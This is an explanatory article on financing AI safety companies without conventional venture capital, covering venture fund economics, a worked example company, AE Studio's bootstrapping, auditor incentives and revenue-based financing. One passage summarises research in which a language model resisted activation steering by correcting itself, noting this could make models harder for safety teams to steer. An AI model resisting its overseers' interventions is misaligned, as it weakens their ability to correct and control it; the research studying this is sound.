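# Financing AI safety companies without conventional venture capital

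## What venture investors need from a company, and what the alternatives change

An AI safety company is a for-profit business whose main product is research, testing, auditing or monitoring that makes AI systems safer. Like most young technology companies, it usually has to pay for staff and software before its revenue covers them. Many founders fill the gap with venture capital, which is money a fund invests in young companies in exchange for shares. The fund expects a few very large successes to pay for many failures, so it demands fast growth. Some founders worry that meeting this demand would pull their company away from safety work.

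An AI safety company can also fund its growth from revenue, borrow against that revenue, apply for grants, or look for investors who accept a slower or smaller return. It can write rules into its charter or ownership structure that make it harder to give up the mission for money. Some of these arrangements replace venture capital, while others are usually combined with it.

### What AI safety companies sell, and to whom

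In *AI Safety Needs Startups*, Landes and Mawby (2026) argue that selling safety as a product spreads it faster than publishing research does. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI risk, published the essay with a list of products for different buyers. Developers of the most capable "frontier" models can buy tools for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and infrastructure for evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do). Firms that build applications on those models can buy misuse monitoring and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. Businesses and governments that rely on AI can buy guardrails that work while the system runs. The list also includes audits, certification and insurance.

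Companies already work in most of these lines of business. *The case for AGI safety products*, an essay from the evaluation company Apollo Research, lists Goodfire for interpretability, Irregular for evaluations and computer security, Gray Swan for red-teaming, and the AI Underwriting Company for standards and insurance. Apollo is also building software that monitors AI coding agents.

Safety startups can sell a wide range of products but may have few buyers. Petersson co-founded Andon Labs, which went through the startup accelerator Y Combinator and sells mainly to researchers. In *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, Petersson writes that many safety startups sell to researchers or government bodies, and that few such customers have money to spend. Petersson recommends charging more, since a customer with no alternative supplier will haggle before walking away. That is good advice for a small firm,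 but it helps a venture investor less, because the investor needs revenue to keep multiplying long after prices have gone up.

Britain has the most detailed count of such firms. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a survey by the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, found 524 firms supplying some form of AI assurance, which means testing and auditing AI systems for others. Only 84 of them were specialists, up from 17 in a 2023 study. The specialists are mostly very small or medium-sized businesses, and together they add an estimated £360 million a year to the economy, or a little over £4 million each on average. Their main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where risk checks are already routine.

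DSIT separates the advice and training that assurance suppliers sell from their technical tools. An adviser needs roughly twice the staff to double revenue, whereas a firm that has built a tool can sell it again at little extra cost. Outside money usually pays for building the tool.

No one knows how large the market will become. DSIT's 2024 survey projected that the UK assurance market could pass £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent rate. Less than a year later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) projected over £18.8 billion for the same year if barriers to AI adoption come down. A founder who expects the lower figure will want to run the company quite differently from an investor who is counting on the higher one.

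### How a venture fund works

A venture fund is a partnership with two kinds of member. The limited partners, typically pension funds, university endowments, foundations and wealthy families, supply nearly all the money. The general partners, who are the venture capitalists, choose the companies, sit on their boards and eventually sell the shares. The venture capitalists a founder deals with therefore have to answer to their own investors.

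Choi, Metrick and Yasuda note that private equity partnerships, which include venture funds, usually end after ten years, and that the contract signed at the start sets how the managers are paid. According to Huether, Robinson and colleagues (2017), managers on standard venture terms receive an annual fee of 2–2.5% of the money committed, often lower once the fund has stopped making new investments, plus 20–25% of the net gains on investments the fund has sold.

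Under these terms, a fund's companies must return a higher multiple than the fund's investors receive. A $100 million fund that charges 2% a year for ten years, with no reduction, spends $20 million on fees and has $80 million left to invest. If the managers aim to triple their investors' money, the fund must collect $350 million from selling its shares in companies: $300 million for the limited partners and $50 million, a fifth of the $250 million profit, for the managers. Each dollar invested must therefore return about $4.40 on average. If half the companies return nothing, the other half must return an average of almost nine times the investment.

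Venture funds commonly aim to triple their investors' money, but few do. *Q3 2025 VC Fund Performance*, from Carta, whose software keeps ownership records for startups and funds, describes a threefold return as the usual mark of an exemplary fund. Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* reports that among funds that began in 2017, the median stood at 1.89 times the money paid in, and the top tenth started at 4.08 times. For 2019 funds, the figures were 1.33 and 3.01. Roughly one 2019 fund in ten has therefore tripled its money so far, but most of these funds still hold unsold shares, so the returns are partly on paper and will change.

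The managers can't pay anyone without an exit, meaning a sale of the company or a stock-market listing that turns shares into cash. Exits have been getting slower. According to MSCI's *Private markets holding onto assets for longer* (2026), the average age of the investments that venture funds still hold rose from around two years in 2000 to almost six in late 2025. Funds often run past their tenth year as a result. Even so, a manager who invests in the fund's third year and waits eight years for a sale is late, and the partnership was not designed for a founder who would rather never sell.

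### A few companies produce most of the returns

Managers accept so many failures because venture investments follow a power law, in which a small share of them produces most of the profit. The largest recent dataset comes from StepStone, an investment firm that analysed 126,000 deals made between 2000 and 2024. iCapital's *Chasing Outliers* reports that about 3% of those deals generated nearly half of all returns, and that almost half of the deals lost money.

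Other datasets also show that only a few venture investments in a hundred are big winners. The venture investor Seth Levine has published data from Correlation Ventures, a venture firm, on more than 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013. Almost two thirds lost money, and only about 4% returned more than ten times the investment. This loss rate differs from the one above, perhaps because the two datasets cover different deals and years. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) reports that a later rerun gave similar results. In the older records in a16z's *Performance Data and the Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital*, about 6% of investments made by hundreds of funds since 1985 yielded around 60% of the returns.

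A single fund has few chances to find such a winner. *VC Fund Returns Are More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2020) puts a typical portfolio at 25 to 40 companies. If each company had an independent 4% chance of returning ten times the investment, a fund with 30 companies would have about a 29% chance (0.96³⁰) of finding none. Real managers do not choose companies at random, however. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) traced investments in 68,010 companies to the individuals behind them and found that 5% of venture capitalists accounted for about 90% of net profits. Past success also predicted later success, which suggests some skill or better access to good companies. But only 38% of venture capitalists with at least one investment had ever backed a company that met the study's definition of a success.

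A manager in this position has good reason to ask how large a company could become before asking how likely it is to survive. StepStone Group found that modest successes, companies sold for 1.5 to 2.5 times the investment, contributed only 9% of the cumulative returns of mature venture funds.

### The example company

A hypothetical company that tests AI systems for other firms illustrates the consequences. Its revenue is $2 million in year 1 and grows by 30% a year. Running the tests uses 40 cents of each dollar of revenue, leaving a gross margin of 60%. Sales, research and management use another 45 cents, leaving an operating margin of 15%. Operating profit is therefore $300,000 in year 1 and about $1.9 million in year 8. The company needs $1 million to turn its testing methods into a software product.

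Suppose an investor pays that $1 million for 10% of the shares, and that no later share issue dilutes the stake. At the end of year 8 the owners sell the company for twice that year's revenue:

- Revenue in year 8 is $2 million × 1.3⁷, or about $12.5 million.
- The sale price is about $25 million.
- The investor's 10% is worth about $2.5 million, which is 2.5 times the investment, or 12% a year over eight years.

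The company made a profit every year, its revenue grew sixfold, and the investor earned a return that many people would be happy with. But the $2.5 million is less than 1% of the $300 million that a $100 million fund is trying to hand back.

That is partly due to the size of the cheque. A fund with $80 million to spread over 40 companies would put $2 million into each, and at the same multiple each stake would return $5 million, or 1.7% of the target. The sale price matters too. If a buyer paid five times revenue, the same ratio the investor paid, the original 10% would fetch about $6.3 million, or 2%. Either return would still be too small to make the company one of the winners a fund depends on.

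A sound business can be a poor venture investment because its success is too small to cover the losses on a fund's other investments. A fund that held only companies like the example would turn its $80 million into $200 million. After the managers' share, the limited partners would have 1.8 times their money, close to the median for 2017 funds. But nobody can assemble such a portfolio in advance. If half the holdings return nothing and the other half do as well as the example company, the fund collects $100 million, and its investors get their money back after ten years with no gain.

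To count as a winner, the company would have to return ten times the $1 million investment, which means its owners would need to sell it for $100 million. At twice revenue, that requires revenue of $50 million in year 8 and growth of about 58% a year instead of 30%. A faster-growing company would probably sell for a higher multiple, which would lower the required revenue a little, but the further share issues that usually pay for such growth would raise it again. These figures apply to a fairly small fund. iCapital points out that even a tenfold return on $10 million has little effect on a fund of $1 billion.

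### The pull towards larger markets

At $1 million per customer, the example company would need fifty customers to reach $50 million in revenue, and there are not fifty developers of frontier models. It would have to sell to banks, hospitals and software firms, which may care more about embarrassing errors or ordinary hacking than about the dangers the founders had in mind. DSIT found that most British buyers of assurance are trying to protect their reputations. A company can serve such buyers honestly and usefully but, after some years, be spending little staff time on the original problem.

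Founders and investors describe this pull. A founder of Coordinal Research, a group that set out to automate safety research, wrote in *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* that it is hard to find a big enough market for important safety work outside cybersecurity and evaluations. Landes and Mawby, who want more safety startups, concede that many will drift into adjacent markets with better short-term growth, or into making AI more capable. Rosenblatt, the chief executive of the software firm AE Studio, agrees that safety startups may optimise for what appeals to investors, but he has some hope that investors who care about safety will think further ahead than most.

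All this is testimony, and nobody seems to have measured how often drift happens. A reply defending the *AI Safety Needs Startups* essay, in the discussion beneath it, objects that too few cases are known to call drift an established pattern. Landes and Mawby also argue that drift can be healthy, since a company that cannot find a buyer may have been working on the wrong problem. That is sometimes true, but it is a weak defence where the people at risk are not the customers, because a lack of buyers is then little evidence of how large the danger is. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston, whose Safe AI Fund invests in safety startups, describes the investors as "chasing returns" and expects safety to follow as a side effect. But he accepts that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to work for some of the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems.

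Venture investors may pay for a much bigger company than the one that exists, as Irregular's did. In September 2025, Irregular (2025) announced $80 million in funding, led by the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, when its annual revenue was in the millions. For those investors to triple their money, their shares must one day be worth $240 million. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* presents the existing revenue as a start with much room to grow. Irregular was still doing safety work at the time, with customers that included OpenAI and Anthropic.

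There is still a case for taking venture capital. Landes and Mawby put venture investment in AI at around $190 billion in 2025, far more than philanthropy can offer, and they note that a company with many possible investors does not depend on the views of one grantmaker. Less of this money is available to most companies than the total suggests, though. Fortune (2026) reported that half of all US venture money in 2025 went into 0.05% of the deals, the largest being OpenAI's $40 billion round. Petersson's argument for scale is more about influence. Petersson acknowledges that growing fast can mean giving votes to investors who put profit first, but argues that founders who stay small to keep their purpose pure give up most of the good they might have done.

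### Three questions to ask of any structure

The terms determine whether a founder can raise money without the pressure that comes with venture capital, and three questions cover most of what matters in those terms.

Control of a company means the power to appoint directors, change the company's purpose and approve a sale. In a typical venture deal, the founders share control with investors, who often get a board seat and a veto over some decisions along with their shares. An investor with 10% of the shares can therefore have more influence than 10% of the votes would give it.

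A company's surplus is whatever remains after it has paid its costs, taxes and debts, including the proceeds if somebody buys it. Ordinary shareholders divide the surplus in proportion to their shares, with no upper limit, so the possibility of a hundredfold return can strongly influence an investor's advice.

*How are investors repaid?* Venture investors rely on an exit for repayment. The example company would earn about $7 million in operating profit over its eight years, several times the $1 million it raised. But even if it paid out all of that profit, a 10% shareholder would receive only around $700,000 before tax, so without a sale the venture investor would lose money. A financier with a different contract could be repaid from the same profits without a sale.

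The alternatives to venture capital serve different purposes, though people often discuss them as substitutes for one another. Bootstrapping (growing on customer revenue and the founders' own money), revenue-based financing, redeemable equity, patient capital and grants are sources of money. A return cap, which limits what an investor can receive, is a term that founders can attach to an investment, including one from a venture fund. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Steward-ownership, purpose trusts and golden shares are ownership designs that determine who holds power over the company and what they may do with it.

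In January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was leaving its nonprofit host to become a PBC, and that it had introduced its own governance mechanisms to protect its mission (Apollo Research, 2026). As a PBC, Apollo can sell shares to investors, but it still has to find them, and the legal form does not determine what they may ask for. Apollo evidently did not think that the form alone would protect its mission.

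| Structure | What it is | Who controls the company | Who gets the surplus | How investors are repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | Source of money | Founders and investors | All shareholders, without limit | Sale or stock-market listing |
| Bootstrapping | Source of money | Founders | Founders and any staff with shares | No outside investors |
| Revenue-based financing | Source of money | Existing owners | Existing owners, after repayment | A fixed share of revenue, up to an agreed total |
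| Redeemable equity | Source of money | Mostly founders, depending on terms | Shareholders; the investors' part shrinks | The company buys back their shares |
| Patient capital, including evergreen funds | Source of money | Depends on the deal | Shareholders | Dividends, buybacks or a late sale |
| Grants | Source of money | Existing owners, within the grant's conditions | Existing owners | Usually no repayment |
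| Return cap | Term of an investment | Not affected by the cap | Investors up to the cap, then others | As the deal provides, up to the cap |
| Public benefit corporation | Legal form | Shareholders and directors | Shareholders | As in any other company |
| Steward-ownership, often through a purpose trust | Ownership design | People tied to the mission, or trustees | The mission, after any agreed return to investors | Dividends or buybacks, without a sale of control |
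| Golden share | Ownership design | The usual owners, subject to a veto | Shareholders | As usual, though the holder may block a sale |

A company can combine options from several rows. The example company could register as a PBC, put its voting shares in a purpose trust and take its $1 million as an advance against revenue. But some combinations don't work. Once a trust holds control and may not sell it, a conventional venture fund loses its usual exit, so the founders need funding that can be repaid from profits, and the company has to earn those profits in time.

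## Bootstrapping, or growth paid for by customers

A bootstrapped company has no outside investors to repay, so its founders keep control and the surplus, but growth takes longer. The example company's profits over eight years would pay for its $1 million product about seven times over, though the early profits are small.

### How soon profits can pay for a product

The example company makes $300,000 in year 1 and $390,000 in year 2, and its total reaches $1 million about seven months into year 3. A rival that took $1 million from an investor at the start would by then have had more than two and a half years to build and sell its own product. If the founders save their profits and pay tax on them at, say, 25%, they don't have $1 million until early in year 4.

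Instead of saving until they can pay for the whole product, founders could build it in stages, spending each year's profit as it comes in. This is usually better because they can pay for the last stage at about the time they would otherwise have started building, and customers who try an early version may show them what to build next. Building in stages works for a product that is useful in parts, such as a library of automated tests, but not for one that does nothing until it is finished.

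A profitable company can also run out of cash, because large customers often pay weeks or months after the work, while staff expect wages every month. If the example company's customers take 60 days to pay, they owe it about $329,000 at the end of year 1. That is $29,000 more than the year's profit, so if the company started with an empty bank account, it would end the year overdrawn by that amount. Deposits have the opposite effect. If customers pay for three months' work in advance, the company holds about $493,000 of their money at the end of year 1, on top of its profit.

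| When customers pay | Cash after year 1 | Cash after year 2 | Cash after year 3 | Cash reaches $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On completion | $300,000 | $690,000 | $1.2 million | Month 8 of year 3 |
| 60 days after completion | –$29,000 | $263,000 | $641,000 | Month 9 of year 4 |
| Three months in advance | $793,000 | $1.33 million | $2.03 million | Month 5 of year 2 |

These figures leave out tax and assume that the company spends nothing on the product in the meantime. Payment terms alone move the date by more than two years, so a founder who can't raise prices may still gain a lot by asking for a deposit. But the company owes work in return for each deposit. Of the $1.33 million in the bank after year 2, about $641,000 is payment for tests it hasn't yet run. If the founders spend that money on software and new orders then stop, they will owe customers months of testing and have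 no money to pay the testers.

### AE Studio

AE Studio, the Los Angeles consultancy that Rosenblatt runs, has tried to fund safety research with profits from other work. It describes itself as bootstrapped since 2016, with no outside investors and 150 staff. AE Studio's *Alignment Scientist/Engineer*, a 2026 job advert, lists 160 staff, 25 of whom form the core team for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend). On its profile on the jobs site Built In, the company also says it has no venture capital, private equity or outside shareholders. All of this information comes from the company itself, though its statements about its ownership have been consistent.

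AE Studio's main business is ordinary software and data science, so it isn't quite an AI safety company. Its advertised projects include pricing and network-planning models for the airline Azul, learning apps for schools, and a system that turns invoices into structured data. It also sells evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring, and invites clients to commission alignment research or fund an existing project.

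AE Studio's *AE and AI Alignment* describes the company's original plan, which was to build a profitable consultancy, develop startups inside it, and put the proceeds into brain-computer interfaces. The founders hoped that this technology would make people more capable, and so better able to deal with advanced AI. In 2022, after OpenAI had released several language models in quick succession, AE Studio concluded that brain-computer interfaces would probably arrive too late to help, and it turned to alignment. A company with venture investors on its board would have had to persuade them to support an unprofitable line of research, and then to replace it with another.

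Besides its consulting income, AE Studio reports that it sold one of its internal startups "for millions of dollars". That may have been ElectricSMS, which it sold to a company called ReCharge. So AE Studio has used exits, but it kept the parent company. It has also invested in other people's safety startups, and those stakes go into an equity plan for its staff.

### Who pays for the research

In 2025 AE Studio described its alignment work as "self-funded and independent" and wrote that it reinvested its consulting profits in the research team. It repeated in the 2026 job advert that profits fund the research. On its current alignment page, however, it describes the team as "Independent and grant-funded".

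Much of the outside money seems to come through the AI Alignment Foundation, a US nonprofit that AE Studio founded. The foundation lists the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI), the Amaranth Foundation and Anthropic among its funders. Its four listed lines of research overlap heavily with AE Studio's own. One is gradient routing, which confines what a model learns about a subject to a removable part of the model. Another is the study of how models resist outside interference with their internal workings.

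Anthropic provided the computing power for the largest experiments in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a paper on gradient routing, according to its acknowledgements. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) credits the Flourishing Future Foundation with funding the work. AE Studio has funded some research elsewhere with its own money, including work by the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano, and has sponsored several events.

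The company might want grants because research salaries alone could use up its consulting profit. The job advert offers $180,000 to $240,000 a year to researchers in the US. If all 25 members of the core team earned that, salaries would come to between $4.5 million and $6 million, before any spending on computing. A consultancy with the example company's 15% margin would need revenue of $30 million to $40 million to cover those salaries, or roughly $220,000 to $300,000 for each of its other 135 staff. That is achievable in software consulting, but it would leave no profit for new startups, charity or the owners.

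Profits and grants are probably both paying for the research. The change in wording from "self-funded" to "grant-funded" suggests that grants now cover a large share, but AE Studio's public statements don't include its revenue or profit, the size of the grants, the amount it still contributes, or whether the foundation pays it for its researchers' time. The foundation's tax returns may contain some of this information, since US charities generally have to make theirs public, but AE Studio is a private company and can keep its accounts to itself. AE Studio has also described its charitable giving as 5% of profits in one place and 5% of revenue in another. For a company with a 15% margin, 5% of revenue would be a third of the profit.

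AE Studio's independence is also only partial. The company says that because it has no investors, nobody can tell it to stop funding alignment research, but this is true only of the share it pays for itself. A grantmaker can't give the company orders, but it can decline to renew a grant, and then the owners have to find the money or let researchers go. Bootstrapping may have helped the research most in the early years, when consulting profits paid for it and AE Studio had little record in alignment to show a funder.

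### What the research has produced

An AI model trained on enough virology to help a vaccine researcher may also help someone make a weapon. A developer could train one model without the virology texts for most users and another with them for trusted laboratories, but each would need its own expensive training run. In the gradient-routing paper, Roland and colleagues instead add a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. The virology module learns from all the virology texts, while the shared part of the network learns from only some of them. Most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module, so the developer can remove it by switching the module off.

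The researchers tested the method on models with 800 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), using virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language as the removable subjects. One training run gave them roughly the same results as training five separate models. No developer can label everything it trains on, and the method did especially well when half of the training texts had no subject label. On a scale where 1 is the performance of an ordinary model trained on everything, the model with its modules switched off scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, against 0.85 for a model trained on filtered data.

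The researchers acknowledge several limits. The largest model had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. An existing technique that attaches small adapters to a finished model did about as well in several tests. The researchers also do not know whether the separation survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

The other paper is closer to basic science. McKenzie and colleagues strengthened an unrelated concept inside a language model while it was answering a question, so that the answer drifted off topic. The largest of their five models, Llama-3.3-70B, sometimes broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer, even though the interference continued. This happened in 3.8% of its responses, compared with less than 1% for each of the smaller models. When the researchers suppressed 26 internal features linked to self-correction,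 the model made about a quarter fewer attempts to correct itself. Resistance to interference could make a model harder for attackers to manipulate, but also harder for safety teams to steer.

Earlier work includes a survey of more than 100 alignment researchers and a study of attacks on language models that won best paper at a machine-learning safety workshop in 2022. The steering paper appeared at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. This is a respectable record for a team of 25 inside a consultancy, but consulting profits did not pay for all of the work. Anthropic employed two of the gradient-routing paper's co-authors and supplied the computing power.

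It is less clear whether anyone will buy the results. In September 2026, AE Studio announced that its gradient-routing system had become "Awardable" on a US defence department marketplace. The label lets government buyers contract for the system more quickly, but it is not a contract.

### Other self-funded firms

DSIT counted 84 specialist assurance firms in Britain. Many are so small that customers probably pay for most of their growth, but size alone doesn't establish who financed a firm. BABL AI, ORCAA, Trail of Bits and EquiStamp, which sell audits, security reviews or evaluations, may also have grown without investors or grants, but this is unconfirmed. AE Studio is therefore the only confirmed case, and we can't infer from one surviving firm how often others fail.

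### When client work crowds out research

The first worry about bootstrapping is that serving customers takes up time the founders meant to spend on something else. In the example company, every 40 cents spent on running tests brings in a dollar of revenue. If most of that spending is wages, a tester who costs $200,000 a year brings in $500,000. Suppose the founders move one such tester to the new product in year 1 and can't find a replacement. Revenue falls to $1.5 million while costs stay at $1.7 million. The $300,000 profit becomes a $200,000 loss, so a founder who understands this will keep putting the product off.

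AE Studio has partly avoided the problem by keeping a separate research team. The team is still small, with about 16% of the staff ten years after the company began and four years after it turned to alignment. A nonprofit with the same number of employees could put nearly all of them on research if it had the funding.

There are two decent replies. First, client work trains people. An engineer at AE Studio built customer-support systems for banks and insurers before moving to alignment. Second, client work can itself be safety work. AE Studio began working for the interpretability company Goodfire in 2024, and AE Studio's *Unlock Your Business Potential with AE's Custom Software and AI Solutions* offers engineers to alignment researchers who have more ideas than staff.

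The essay *there should be more alignment driven startups* argues that customer feedback can direct a business's efforts well. That is convincing for tools that customers use every day, but less so for research into dangers that no customer has yet met, which is the kind AE Studio set out to do. The essay also favours investors who fund speculative experiments and earn outsized rewards if these work, so it hardly argues for bootstrapping. Rosenblatt too welcomes investors in safety startups, and evidently doesn't believe that every safety company should copy AE Studio's model.

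### When a few AI developers provide most of the revenue

A company that does only safety work has the opposite problem, because it may depend on very few customers. Suppose one AI developer provides $1 million of the example company's $2 million revenue in year 1. If that developer leaves, the company saves $400,000 in testing costs but still has to pay $900,000 for sales, research and management, so it loses $300,000 that year. At these margins, the company goes into loss if it loses any customer that provides more than a quarter of its revenue. A bootstrapped company has only its savings to cover such losses while it looks for a replacement, whereas a venture-backed one could use its investors' money.

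AE Studio's airline and school customers protect it from this danger, but serving them takes its staff away from safety work. A bootstrapped founder can reduce one of these problems mostly by accepting more of the other. Selling the same safety tests to banks and hospitals is perhaps the best compromise, although it leads into the adjacent markets that worry critics of venture capital.

Grants do not remove the dependence on AI developers as much as one might expect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced a total of £27 million for its Alignment Project, of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are backers too. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so even the largest would pay only about six researchers at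 AE Studio's advertised salaries for a year. (The AI Alignment Foundation does not specify which of the institute's programmes supported it.)

Private philanthropy can have the same weakness. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant. Its funder, Coefficient Giving, was waiting for two stock-market listings to provide its next round of funding. Depending on a customer is at least more direct, since both sides know what the money is for.

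### When the company under test pays the tester

An evaluator that wants a second contract has a reason to go easy on the customer in its first report. It can do this without falsifying anything, by choosing easier tests, stopping its search sooner, or describing a serious fault in mild language. Bootstrapping can strengthen this incentive, because a firm without reserves can't afford to lose a large customer, but it also means that no investor is pressing the firm to win that customer.

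The usual reply is that a tester needs a good reputation to stay in business. This holds when the report's readers are also its buyers, as when a bank pays for tests of a model it is considering. It is weaker when an AI developer pays for a report meant to reassure someone else.

The best evidence on how auditors behave when the companies they audit pay them comes from another industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat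 some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. AI testing is also harder to check than a chimney reading, since two honest evaluators may disagree about how dangerous a model is.

A small firm can't set up a central fund by itself, but it can ask for a fixed fee in advance, which also helps its cash flow, and for a contract that lets it publish its findings. Whether a frontier developer would agree depends on how badly it needs the report.

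### Whether audit laws will bring steadier revenue

A law can create that need. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. This work would suit a bootstrapped firm because it recurs every year. Developers also can't cancel a compulsory audit to cut costs, as they can with voluntary testing.

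The market may be small, however. If the law covered five developers and each paid $1 million a year, winning every contract would bring the example company $5 million a year, less than its own plan projects for year 5. To win them, it would have to beat large accounting and consulting firms, which can more easily carry the legal risk of signing an audit. With all five contracts, no single customer would provide more than a quarter of its revenue, but every contract would depend on one law that legislators could repeal or weaken.

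A legal duty to buy an audit does not remove the buyer's influence over the auditor either. The Gujarat factories were also under such a duty. If developers can choose among auditors, some will prefer a lenient one, and a strict firm could lose work. Much therefore depends on who appoints the auditors and whether anyone checks their work. Several years of audit contracts would still give a company the predictable income that financiers look for when advancing money against revenue.

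## Revenue-based financing and redeemable equity

In revenue-based financing, a company receives an advance and repays it with a fixed share of its revenue until it has paid an agreed total. The financier owns no shares and doesn't need an exit. An investor in redeemable equity gets shares, but the company buys most of them back over the following years. Either arrangement would give the example company its $1 million at once instead of more than two years later, and the owners would not have to sell the business to repay it.

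### The repayment rule

A revenue-based contract has three main terms: the advance, the share of revenue, and the return cap, stated as a multiple of the advance. Each month or quarter the company pays

payment = share × revenue,

and it stops when its payments add up to advance × cap. Teten and Finney, two fund managers who use a related kind of contract, give typical shares of 2–8% and typical caps of 1.35 to 2.2.

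Suppose the example company takes $1 million at 6% of revenue, with repayment capped at 1.6 times that amount. It owes $1.6 million, so it finishes paying once it has earned $26.7 million in revenue ($1.6 million ÷ 0.06), however long that takes, so the annual cost depends on how fast the company grows.

| Revenue growth per year | Last payment | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 4 of year 14 | About 7% |
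| 30% | Month 2 of year 7 | About 12% |
| 58% | Month 9 of year 5 | About 14% |

These rates assume one payment at the end of each year. Monthly payments would raise the 12% rate to about 13.5%. The financier collects $1.6 million in every case but gets it sooner from a fast-growing company, which is why Impact Terms' *Alternative Exits* warns that the same cap can produce very different returns. The arrangement is fairly favorable to founders, since they pay the highest rate when the business is doing well.

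The venture investor in the example also earned 12% a year, by selling a 10% stake at the end of year 8 for a profit of $1.5 million. The revenue-based financier makes a smaller profit of $600,000 but, unlike the venture investor, doesn't need a buyer for the company.

Payments of 6% of revenue take 40% of the company's operating profit, or $120,000 of $300,000 in year 1. The founders have to decide whether launching the product about two and a half years sooner is worth $600,000. At its present operating margin, the company would need $4 million of extra sales to earn that much, though software should have a higher margin than testing.

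A real financier might not wait until year 7 to be repaid. Lighter Capital's *What Is Revenue-Based Financing and How Does It Work?* (2025) lists repayment terms of one to five years. To pay $1.6 million within five years, the example company would have to hand over almost 9% of its revenue, or 59% of its operating profit. If it kept the share at 6%, it could support an advance of only about $680,000.

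### How it differs from loans and shares

A bank loan has fixed payments, and the borrower saves interest by repaying early. A revenue-based advance usually carries a flat fee instead. In an example from Lighter Capital, which sells this kind of finance, a startup receives $500,000 for three years and repays 1.2 times that amount, so the fee is $100,000. With even monthly payments, the fee equals an annual rate of about 12%. If the startup grows fast enough to repay everything in one year, the fee is still $100,000, and the annual rate rises to about 35%.

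Venture debt is a loan to a company that already has venture investors. According to Teten and Finney, lenders sometimes take warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price, and often want a well-known fund to have invested within the past six months. A founder who is avoiding venture capital therefore usually can't get venture debt.

Ordinary shareholders have no right to repayment, but there is no limit on what they can earn. A revenue-based financier's return is capped, so it has little reason to press a company for a hundredfold success. Lighter Capital, one such financier, also asks for neither shares nor a board seat.

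Contracts called revenue-based financing can differ greatly in what a company owes if it fails. deBanked's *Diversity of Products Within Revenue-Based Financing* explains that some are loans, which the company must repay, often by a final deadline. Others are purchases of future revenue, so if the revenue never arrives, the company may owe nothing. Some payment processors advance money against sales but require a minimum payment each month. A founder who wants payments to fall in a bad year should check for a deadline or a minimum payment before comparing caps.

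### When computing costs take most of the revenue

The financier takes its share from revenue, before the company pays for anything else. A 6% share of revenue is 10% of gross profit at the example company's 60% gross margin and 24% at a 25% margin.

Some AI companies do have margins that low. *The Working Capital Crisis Inside the AI Transition*, an essay on how AI companies pay for computing, cites an estimate by the venture firm Bessemer that the fastest-growing companies built on AI models have gross margins of about 25%. A safety company could have a similar margin if it used a large model to check everything its customers' AI systems did. With that margin and the same overheads, the example company would lose 20 cents on each dollar of revenue before paying the financier.

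Timing makes this worse because model providers increasingly want payment in advance, while customers who pay by usage do so afterwards. In the essay's example, a company pays for computing 30 days before using it and collects from customers 45 days after, so it has to finance 75 days of computing costs. According to the essay, ordinary revenue-based finance fits such companies badly because the financier considers their total revenue but not the computing costs behind it. Its author accepts that falling computing costs could make the problem temporary. A testing company may also be able to avoid the bill if the AI developer supplies the computing, as Anthropic did for AE Studio's gradient-routing research.

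### Redeemable equity

A redeemable-equity investor buys a stake in a company, and the company's later payments give the investor a return and shrink the stake. Teten and Finney use the name "flexible VC" for contracts that combine such payments with the chance of a venture-style gain. In the typical version they describe, the investor starts with 5–20% of the company, waits one to three years, then collects 2–8% of revenue until it has received two to five times its investment. By then the company has bought back 50–90% of the stake. If the company sells shares to venture investors in the meantime, the payments stop and the investor becomes an ordinary shareholder.

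Indie.vc, a US fund that began in 2015, published its contract for others to copy. In the third version, the company pays the investor a share of gross revenue every month until the investor has received three times its investment. Each payment buys back a proportional part of the investor's stake, so a 10% stake falls to 7% when the investor has recovered its original investment and to 1% when the payments are complete. If someone buys the company before the payments are complete, the investor gets its remaining percentage of the price or the unredeemed part of its investment, whichever is greater.

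Suppose the example company sold a 10% stake on these terms for $1 million, with a 6% share of revenue and payments from year 1. (The published contract leaves the revenue share blank.) The table shows what three kinds of investor would have received by the end of year 8.

| What happens to the company | Ordinary shares | Revenue-based advance | Redeemable equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth, no sale | Nothing, unless it pays dividends | $0.96 million, more to come | $0.96 million, more to come |
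| 30% growth, sold for $25 million | $2.5 million | $1.6 million | $3.2 million |
| 58% growth, sold for $100 million | $10 million | $1.6 million | $4 million |

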